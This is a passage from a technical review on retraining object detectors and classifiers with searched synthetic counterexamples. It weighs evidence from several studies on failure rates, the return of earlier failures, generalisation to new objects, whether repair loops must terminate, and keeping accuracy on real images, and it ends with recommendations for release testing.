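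The search times are better evidence than the scores on the failure test sets, because each search starts again with random scenes, which avoids the selection effect. If the first three searches tested scenes at the same speed and collected the same number of failures, the ratio of search times implies that the failure rate fell by a factor of 26/6, or about 4.3, over two rounds of retraining. The original detector failed on about 1% of random scenes, so the rate would have dropped to about 0.24%. Scores on the original test set also rose, and the best third-round detector reached 99.7% for both precision and recall, so the improvement extended to random scenes from the generator's whole range.

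But by then the training set had roughly doubled, so some of the improvement may have come simply from more data and longer training.

The later failures were rarer but more severe. Precision on the failures found in each detector's own search fell from 69.6% for the original detector to 59.2% and then 53.1% for the two later ones. Recall rose from 79.8% to 84.1%, then fell to 70.2%. A longer search time shows that failures have become less frequent, but safety also depends on how severe they are.

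### Failures that come back

Detectors from later rounds mostly did worse on the first-round failures, which suggests that retraining did not repair a class of failure for good. The first-round detector chosen for the next search had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 92.2% on those failures. Of the eight detectors from the second and third rounds, six had lower precision and seven had lower recall.

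All four third-round detectors did worse on the first-round failures than the second-round detector they built on, losing 3 to 15 points of precision and 2 to 13 points of recall. On the second-round failures, all four lost precision and three lost recall. One of them had a recall of 80.6% on the first-round failures, barely above the 79.8% of the original detector, which was trained without counterexamples.

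Dreossi and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on the original test set did not decrease. This is nearly right, though precision fell by up to 0.2 points in three cases. They don't discuss the losses on earlier failures.

The detectors may have partly forgotten what they learned from the first round. That round's images stayed in the training set, but their share fell from about 15% to 8 or 9% as the set grew. Training minimises the average loss over the whole set, so errors on a small group of images can increase if errors elsewhere decrease.

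Chance explains the decline between the second and third rounds at least as well. The second-round detector that went forward was the best of four, so its 86.5% precision on the first-round failures was probably partly luck. The other three second-round detectors scored 73 to 77%, and three of the four third-round detectors scored 71 to 75%. If the 86.5% was exceptional, precision declined little between the two rounds.

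The table shows another sign of large random variation. In the third round, raising the share of added images from 17% to 35% lowered precision on the newest failures from 87.9% to 77.0%. Doubling the examples of a failure should not make a detector so much worse at handling it. The figures are averages over five experiments, but the paper does not report their spread, so even ten-point differences are hard to interpret.

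Whatever the cause, engineers can't assume that fixes from earlier rounds will survive later retraining. They should keep the failure test set from every round and test each new detector on all of them, as programmers rerun old tests after changing their code. Training several detectors on each training set would show whether an old failure has really returned or the result is just chance variation between training runs.

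### New objects of the same kind

The clearest test with new objects used a classifier rather than a detector. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) bought 30 detailed 3D models, each from a different category, such as school bus, cab or traffic light. A program randomly rotated and moved each one against a plain grey background. Inception-v3, a classifier that does well on ordinary photographs, recognised the typical object in only 3% of these poses.

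The detector YOLOv3 also failed on most of the poses that the classifier Inception-v3 had confidently misread. Ignoring how well the boxes fitted, YOLOv3 gave the right label for only 24.5% of those poses, compared with 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had recognised with high confidence. Most of these failures would therefore remain if the classifier were trained with a different random seed.

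Alcorn and colleagues used AlexNet, an older classifier, for the retraining experiment. They added 1,300 failing images of each object to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and gave the new images 30 categories of their own. They then tested the network on a million random poses of each object and on seven 3D models it had never seen, each from the same category as one of the 30 objects. The table gives median error rates in per cent. A high-confidence error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 70%.

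| Objects | Error before | Error after | High-confidence error before | High-confidence error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 objects used in training | 99.67 | 6.7 | 87.8 | 1.9 |
| 7 held-out objects | 99.81 | 89.2 | 48.2 | 33.3 |

These were fresh random poses, not selected failures, so the selection effect can't explain the improvement. The network had learned to recognise the 30 objects from almost any angle, but it still failed about nine times in ten with a different object from the same category. If it had been tested only on the training objects, retraining would have appeared to nearly solve the problem.

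Alcorn and colleagues suggest two reasons. The network may have used the grey background to recognise that an image belonged to one of the 30 new categories rather than the original 1,000. It could then tell the 30 objects apart by features such as colour or texture, without learning their shapes. A network that recognised the background and guessed at random among the 30 would be wrong 96.7% of the time, so an error of 89.2% is only somewhat better than guessing.

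The experiment also had one 3D model per category, so the added images could not show which features belong to school buses in general and which belong to that particular bus. This is less of a problem in the car studies, because their detectors learned a single category from 13 or 36 car models. The experiment's result is a reason to test those detectors on new cars, but it isn't evidence that they would fail. An engineer with 36 models could keep six out of the training images and the search, build scenes of the failure class from those six, and compare the scores.

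Alcorn and colleagues thought that many more 3D objects might help but had no large collection of sufficient quality. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues built such a collection, with 1,000 objects from 100 categories. They report that training on difficult viewpoints of these objects makes classifiers more robust on unseen objects too.

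Ruan and colleagues also changed the search. An earlier method looked for difficult viewpoints around a single centre for each object, and they found that classifiers trained this way overfitted to that kind of search. Their method keeps several centres for each object, so that one can cover views from below, for example, while another covers views from behind. It also shares difficult viewpoints among objects of the same category, since a view that causes the classifier to misclassify one object often does the same for others. The results support the case for variety, but the researchers added more objects and improved the search at the same time, and either change could have produced much of the gain.

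### Whether the loop has to end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied an idealised version of the search-and-retrain loop, which bears on whether repeating it would eventually produce a detector with no failures left. In each round, a program called a verifier either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. If it finds one, a repair step adjusts the network to handle every counterexample found so far, while keeping it as good as possible at its ordinary task. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexamples remain.

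Whether it must end depends on the model, the allowed inputs and the kind of counterexample:

| Setting | Does the loop have to end? |
|---|---|
| Linear models, with a linear requirement and inputs in a bounded region with flat sides | Yes |
| A single neuron of a common type, with a linear requirement and each input between fixed limits | Yes |
| Neural networks with bounded inputs | Open |
| Neural networks with unbounded inputs | No |
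| Any model, if the verifier may return any counterexample instead of the worst | No |

Both positive results hold because, for these simple models, a worst violation always lies at a corner of the allowed region. The number of corners is finite (a ten-dimensional box has 1,024), so the verifier must run out of new counterexamples. In a neural network, the worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move after every repair, so this argument doesn't apply. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop ends for networks with bounded inputs.

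In their example for the last row, a model has one adjustable number, θ, and outputs θ − x for an input x between 0 and 1. The output must never be negative, and the repair step picks the smallest θ that satisfies this requirement on the counterexamples found so far. The correct answer is θ = 1.

Suppose θ starts at 0. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, it gives x = 1, the repair step sets θ to 1, and the loop ends. A verifier that returns any counterexample might instead give x = 1/6, so θ becomes 1/6. It might then give 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, always slightly above the current θ but below 1/2. Each round repairs a real failure, but θ never reaches 1/2, so the inputs from 1/2 to 1 keep failing.

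A simulator-based failure search resembles this second verifier because it keeps any scene that meets its criterion. In experiments with small networks, Boetius and colleagues found that taking the first available counterexample caused no practical problem and was often faster. So the bad sequence can occur but is apparently not typical.

The retraining loop for a detector is also weaker than the idealised one because training on a counterexample makes the right answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A later round can therefore find the same scene again. So even a positive answer to the open question wouldn't show that retraining a detector must eventually succeed.

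The idealised loop would have to end if the generator could produce only a finite number of scenes, because each round would use up at least one, but this is little help in practice. The 2018 generator has about 1.6 million combinations of background and car models. With only ten settings for each of its other ten parameters, it could produce about 16 quadrillion scenes. Checking each one once, at the generator's speed of roughly three scenes a second, would take more than 100 million years.

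### When a search finds nothing

Boetius and colleagues distinguish a verifier, which can prove that no counterexamples exist, from a falsifier, which can only find them. In one experiment, they repaired a network that reads handwritten digits, using a fast falsifier until it found no more failures and only then calling the verifier. The verifier often still found counterexamples, and the network needed several more repairs. Every search in the detector studies is a falsifier, so it too could stop finding failures while some remain.

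A search with random scenes does allow a limited statistical claim. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent random scenes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 random scenes without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. At the speed of the 2018 generator, 50 hours would cover about 580,000 scenes, and if none of them failed, the upper limit would be about one in 190,000. Dreossi and colleagues stopped their fourth search without reporting how many failures it had found, so it doesn't support such a limit.

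Even this limit applies only to how often failures occur among the sampler's scenes, and the search can easily miss a rare class. If one scene in a million belongs to a class on which the detector always fails, a search of 580,000 scenes has a 56% chance of never drawing one. Scenes of that class may also be far more common on real roads than in the generator.

The formula doesn't apply to an active search, which chooses scenes based on earlier results. Such a search may find rare failures sooner, but it may also stay in one region and miss another. Retraining can also remove mainly the failures that one kind of search finds easily, as may have happened with Simple-PAT. Testing a retrained detector with a different sampler is therefore a better check than rerunning the one that supplied its training images.

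## Whether accuracy on real images is kept

When Dreossi et al. and Fremont et al. retrained their car detectors, scores on the original test sets barely changed, but those test sets were synthetic. A change to the training data can raise the score on synthetic data and lower it on real data. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, Marcus, Vogel et al. (2025) trained a detector on several versions of the same kind of CARLA data. The detector predicted three-dimensional boxes from scans by LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. After each training run, they tested it on held-out CARLA scans from the same version and on real scans from KITTI. The table gives AP for objects of moderate difficulty.

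| CARLA training data | Tested on CARLA | Tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's full-size boxes | 93.2 | 37.3 |
| Boxes shrunk towards the visible part of the car | 89.5 | 62.8 |
| Shrunk boxes and a closer model of the real sensor | 89.6 | 64.3 |
| The same, plus simulated signal strength | 89.9 | 55.5 |

The full-size boxes and the simulated signal strength both made the detector worse on real scans, but an engineer who looked only at the CARLA scores would have kept them.

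### How a real-image score can fall

The full-size boxes did badly because CARLA and the people who labelled KITTI follow different conventions. CARLA's boxes cover a car's full length even when the sensor records only its rear, whereas human labellers tend to draw the box closer to what they can see. Small differences matter because KITTI requires an overlap (IoU) of 70%. A box that is 13% too long, too wide and too high has an IoU of 1/1.13³, or 0.69, with the true box, so it counts as a mistake.

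Targeting also changes the detector's confidence that an object is present. In the earlier example of the 1,000 rendered overlaps, a detector that couldn't distinguish renders from photographs had its confidence that a strip of bumper belonged to a hidden car rise from 17% to 55%. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it would report a car at every such strip. In real photographs only 17% of those strips belong to a hidden car, so about five in six of the new boxes would be false positives. That may be acceptable in a warning system, but it would be a serious problem in a car that brakes automatically whenever the detector reports a car.

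A third cause is fine-tuning, continuing to train a network from its existing weights. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current batch of images. If the batches contain only rendered overlaps, training does not penalise changes that make the detector worse at finding distant cyclists in photographs. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping old images in the batches or by training for fewer steps.

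The overall score may hide the damage. Suppose a test set of photographs contains 10,000 cars, of which 8,000 are in plain view and 2,000 are partly hidden:

| Recall | Plain view | Partly hidden | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 95% | 50% | 86.0% |
| After retraining | 93% | 62% | 86.8% |

Retraining raises overall recall by 0.8 points, but the detector misses 560 cars in plain view, up from 400. The test set may contain a larger share of partly hidden cars than the roads where the detector will run. If 2% of the cars on those roads are partly hidden, retraining lowers recall there from 94.1% to 92.4%.

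### Starting from failures on real images

DESIGNATE's higher scores on Cityscapes photographs show that retraining on searched scenes need not reduce accuracy on real images, at least in segmentation. Two of its three designers had earlier worked on a method that starts from real failures. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, call it SEDE and tested it on networks that monitor drivers. It works as follows:

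1. The program collects the real test images that the network gets wrong.
2. It works out which of the network's internal units contributed most to each wrong answer, and groups images with similar patterns.
3. For each group, a genetic search varies the simulator's settings until it produces a varied set of faces that belong to the group.
4. Two more searches produce faces on which the network fails and close variants on which it succeeds.
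5. A rule-learning algorithm compares the failures with the successes and writes a rule in terms of the simulator's settings. A rule might cover heads turned by more than 60 degrees with the light at an angle above 45 degrees.
6. The simulator generates 50 new faces that fit each group's rule, and the engineer retrains the network.

The rules identified difficult scenes. For 25 of 26 groups, the network was significantly less accurate on simulated faces that fitted the rule than on random ones. But the method can only describe features that the simulator can draw. For one group, the search found no failing faces, possibly because the real images had jewellery in common and the simulator has none.

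Fahmy and colleagues retrain on all the real training images, only 5% of the old simulated ones, and the new faces. They worry that too many simulated images would teach the network features that real faces lack, such as unusually regular shapes. They keep a few of the old simulated images because these include head positions missing from the real ones. They advise using at most about twice as many simulated images as real ones, although their own training sets for head pose had three times as many.

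One task was to sort head poses into nine classes, and the other was to locate 27 points on the face. Neither involves drawing boxes around objects. The table gives accuracy on real images, averaged over ten experiments. For comparison, Fahmy and colleagues also retrained each network with the same number of random simulated faces instead of SEDE's.

| Task and simulator | Real + old simulated + new images | Before | With random faces | With SEDE's faces |
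|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial points, simpler simulator | 6,000 + 150 + 450 | 80.06% | 77.41% | 86.14% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 476 + 1,075 + 350 | 51.65% | 44.33% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, more detailed simulator | 476 + 900 + 500 | 51.03% | 55.57% | 69.68% |

Random faces from the simpler simulator lowered accuracy on real images in both tasks, by 2.7 and 7.3 points. Every column used the same mixing rule, so the rule alone did not preserve accuracy. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that random faces from this simulator were mostly easy, while some of the difficult faces in the old training set were among the 95% discarded. For head pose with the simpler simulator, the training set shrank from 21,976 images to 1,901.

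SEDE's reported gains are probably too high, because it learned from failures in the real test set and generated new faces that imitated them. Fahmy and colleagues also retrained each network three times per experiment and kept the version that scored best on that same test set. They selected the networks retrained on random faces in the same way, but those faces were not based on the test failures. These networks' losses in accuracy are convincing, because picking the best of three would have made them look smaller.

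The head-pose photographs showed only two people, one for training and one for testing, so SEDE may partly have adapted the network to the second person's face. Photographs of a third person, kept out of the whole process, would have been a better test. The networks also classified only about half of the real head poses correctly, so they had more room to improve and less accuracy to lose than a detector that already finds 95% of cars.

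### Altering synthetic vehicles for unseen angles

In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on an actual object detector, YOLOv8. The real images, taken at night with an infrared camera, showed eight kinds of vehicle, including a pickup truck, an SUV and several armoured vehicles. In the training images, each vehicle faced within 20 degrees of one of two opposite directions. In the test images, the vehicles were turned about 90 degrees from those directions. Synthetic images made with the game engine Unity covered the test angles, which were missing from the real training images.

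Explainable AI methods estimate which parts of an input led to a network's output. Mital and colleagues used one called SHAP, which repeatedly hides random parts of an image and measures how the network's confidence changes. They applied it to cases where the detector found a vehicle but named the wrong kind, then altered the 3D models by hand.

In 57 cases, the detector mistook the SUV for a BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier. The SUV's hot bonnet looked like the carrier's hot exhaust, and the detector relied too little on the rest of the SUV. The number of these mistakes fell to 24 after Mital and colleagues removed unrealistic reflections from the synthetic SUV's body. For an anti-aircraft vehicle with a similar problem, they instead made the synthetic model less realistic by darkening its hot engine panel, so that the detector would learn to rely on other features.

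| Training images | mAP at 50% overlap |
|---|---|
| Real only | 90.0 |
| Real and original synthetic | 94.6 |
| Real and synthetic, with the SUV altered | 95.7 |
| Real and synthetic, with the anti-aircraft vehicle altered | 95.7 |
| Real and synthetic, with both altered | 96.1 |

The scores are averages over four random seeds. Showing the detector the missing angles produced three quarters of the total gain, and the alterations added the other 1.5 points. Online hard example mining gave 94.4 with the original synthetic images, so it did not help. The same alterations raised the scores of two larger versions of YOLOv8 by 0.8 and 1.1 points.

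The study gives direct evidence that targeted synthetic images can improve a detector on real ones. It doesn't show whether the detector kept its accuracy at the original angles, because the test set had no images from those angles. The SHAP analysis also used test images, which gives the altered models the same kind of advantage that SEDE had. Another real test set that covers every angle and isn't used to choose the alterations would solve both problems.

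### How much synthetic data to add

Several other studies tested mixtures of real and synthetic data on more than one kind of real scene. Their synthetic images were chosen to show rare objects or add general variety, rather than found by searching for a detector's failures, so the results are only a rough guide to how a mixture of photographs and counterexamples would affect accuracy on real images.

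In *SynthDrive*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2025) built 3D models of rare objects from single pictures and inserted them into real driving scenes. They trained a 3D detector on nuScenes with different amounts of this data, focusing on motorcycles, traffic cones and construction vehicles. NDS, the combined score for nuScenes, also counts errors in properties such as position, size and speed.

| Synthetic data added | Change in mAP | Change in NDS | Change in motorcycle AP |
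|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.1 | +1.7 | +4.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.9 | +4.4 |

Going from 20% to 50% added almost nothing for motorcycles and halved the gain in NDS. With 50%, AP rose by only 0.6 points for cones and fell by 0.1 for construction vehicles.

Most of the gain in mAP must have come from categories other than the three rare ones. The benchmark normally averages ten categories, so a rise of 2.1 points means their AP scores rose by 21 points in total. The rare categories account for only 4.9 of these, which leaves an average of 2.3 points for the other seven. This is reassuring about common objects as a group, although one of them, such as cars, could still have got worse. The size of the gain in these seven categories also suggests that something other than the rare objects helped, perhaps the additional training data.

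Chen and colleagues also added synthetic warning tripods and A-frame signs to their own road images, with synthetic data equal to about 20% of the real data. AP rose from 72.4% to 76.5% for tripods and from 24.3% to 27.4% for signs. They scored only these two objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether detection of ordinary traffic changed.

An industrial study shows that testing on a single set of real images can miss a lot. In *Improving generalization with synthetic training data for deep learning based quality inspection*, Cordier, Gutierrez and Plessis (2022) trained a network to find breaks in car doors, using 10,000 photographs of defective doors, 8,871 random simulated images, or both. They also added 10,000 photographs of undamaged doors to check the effect of more data. The network marked damaged pixels, which they converted to boxes for scoring, and any overlap with the true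 box counted as a match.

All the test images in the table are real, and the scores are mAP on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training images | Same conditions | New cameras and lights | Right door | Rear door | Different-looking breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.913 | 0.452 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.591 |
| Real and undamaged | 0.912 | 0.500 | 0.436 | 0.444 | 0.569 |
| Simulated | 0.316 | 0.183 | 0.402 | 0.446 | 0.099 |
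| Real and simulated | 0.913 | 0.664 | 0.622 | 0.560 | 0.619 |
| All three | 0.922 | 0.699 | 0.663 | 0.590 | 0.610 |

Under the same conditions, adding almost as many simulated images as real ones made no difference to mAP. Under the four changed conditions, it raised mAP by between 0.03 and 0.21. Adding images of undamaged doors made much less difference, so the size of the training set alone doesn't explain the improvement. New photographs of broken doors would have been a stricter comparison. mAP rose on the right and rear doors even though the simulated images showed the same model of door as the real training photographs.

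Training on the simulated images alone gave a score of only 0.316 under ordinary conditions. The images were useful when added to real photographs but would have been a poor replacement for them.

For bad weather and other difficult conditions, generative video models are an alternative to a simulator. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) start from a map of the road and vehicle positions, and use text prompts to turn one layout into many videos, for example with heavy rain or a snowstorm. Another model then discards poor videos. The paper reports that the videos improved three-dimensional object detection and lane detection, especially in difficult scenes, and still helped when the real dataset was large. The prompts describe conditions that people expect to be hard, which may differ from those where a particular detector fails.

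### Fine-tuning or joint training

Engineers can train on synthetic and real images together, or train on synthetic images first and fine-tune on real ones. Marcus and colleagues took the second approach with their LiDAR detector. The table gives AP on real KITTI scans for the version with the closer sensor model.

| Training data | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 91.94 | 82.90 | 80.45 |
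| Synthetic only | 76.89 | 64.29 | 61.52 |
| Synthetic, then about 400 real scans | 91.96 | 81.64 | 79.32 |
| Synthetic, then all real training scans | 92.56 | 82.84 | 81.25 |

Ending training with about 400 real scans recovered nearly all the accuracy of training on real data. It also removed most of the differences in accuracy between the versions of the CARLA data, including the damage from full-size boxes. A small amount of real data can therefore correct for a wrong labelling convention.

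Marcus and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the full real set is slightly better than training on real data alone. This holds for hard objects, where all eight versions of their synthetic data raised the score, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. For moderate objects, six of the eight versions scored slightly lower than real data alone, and all eight scored lower, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, when the boxes were scored in the camera image instead of in three dimensions. These differences are small, and the gains may partly come from extra training, since Dream4Drive's advantage shrank once both detectors trained for longer.

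Marcus and colleagues also cite earlier work with CARLA scans in which fine-tuning on the target data gave significantly better results than training on both kinds of data at once. That supports finishing with real data when the aim is a high score on a real benchmark. When the aim is to repair a rare failure, however, a final stage on real images alone could undo what the detector learned from the counterexamples, because the real training set contains few examples of the failure. Finishing with counterexamples alone could damage ordinary detection.

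Fahmy and colleagues compromise by fine-tuning on new simulated faces and all the real images together. An engineer could find the best order for a detector by training it on the same real images and counterexamples in each order, for the same number of steps. The comparison would need two real test sets, one of ordinary scenes and one of the failure class.

### What a release test should report

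Before releasing a retrained detector, engineers should test it and the old detector on the same real photographs and report the average precision (AP) of each. They should also report missed objects and false positives at the confidence threshold the detector will use in practice. AP summarises performance across many thresholds, so it can stay the same even if false positives increase at that threshold, for example because the retrained detector reports a car wherever a strip of bumper is visible.

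The report should then break the scores down by scene type, such as distance, light, weather and how much of the object is visible. Engineers can weight these scores by how often each type occurs where the detector will run, which would have exposed the loss in the example of 10,000 cars. They should also decide in advance how large a loss they will accept in each type. With 20 types and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about one will appear to get worse by chance, so they should check an apparent loss with more photographs or another training run before rejecting the detector.

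The third part is a set of real photographs of the failure class that nobody has used to find the failures, design the synthetic images or choose between retrained detectors. The set must be large enough to keep the margin of error small. If a detector finds 60% of the partly hidden cars, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with a sample of 100 cars, and about 3 points with 1,000.

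Collecting 1,000 photographs of a rare scene may be difficult, but engineers can safely stage some of the failing scenes, for example by parking one car behind another. For crashes and other scenes they can't stage, the report should state that only synthetic evidence supports the repair.

The scores are most useful in combination:

| Synthetic failures | Real failures | Ordinary photographs | Likely explanation |
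|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Same | The repair carries over to real images |
| Better | Same | Same | The detector learned the renderer's version of the failure |
| Better | Better | Worse | The training mix or fine-tuning damaged ordinary detection |
| Better | Worse | Worse | The synthetic images or their labels are misleading |
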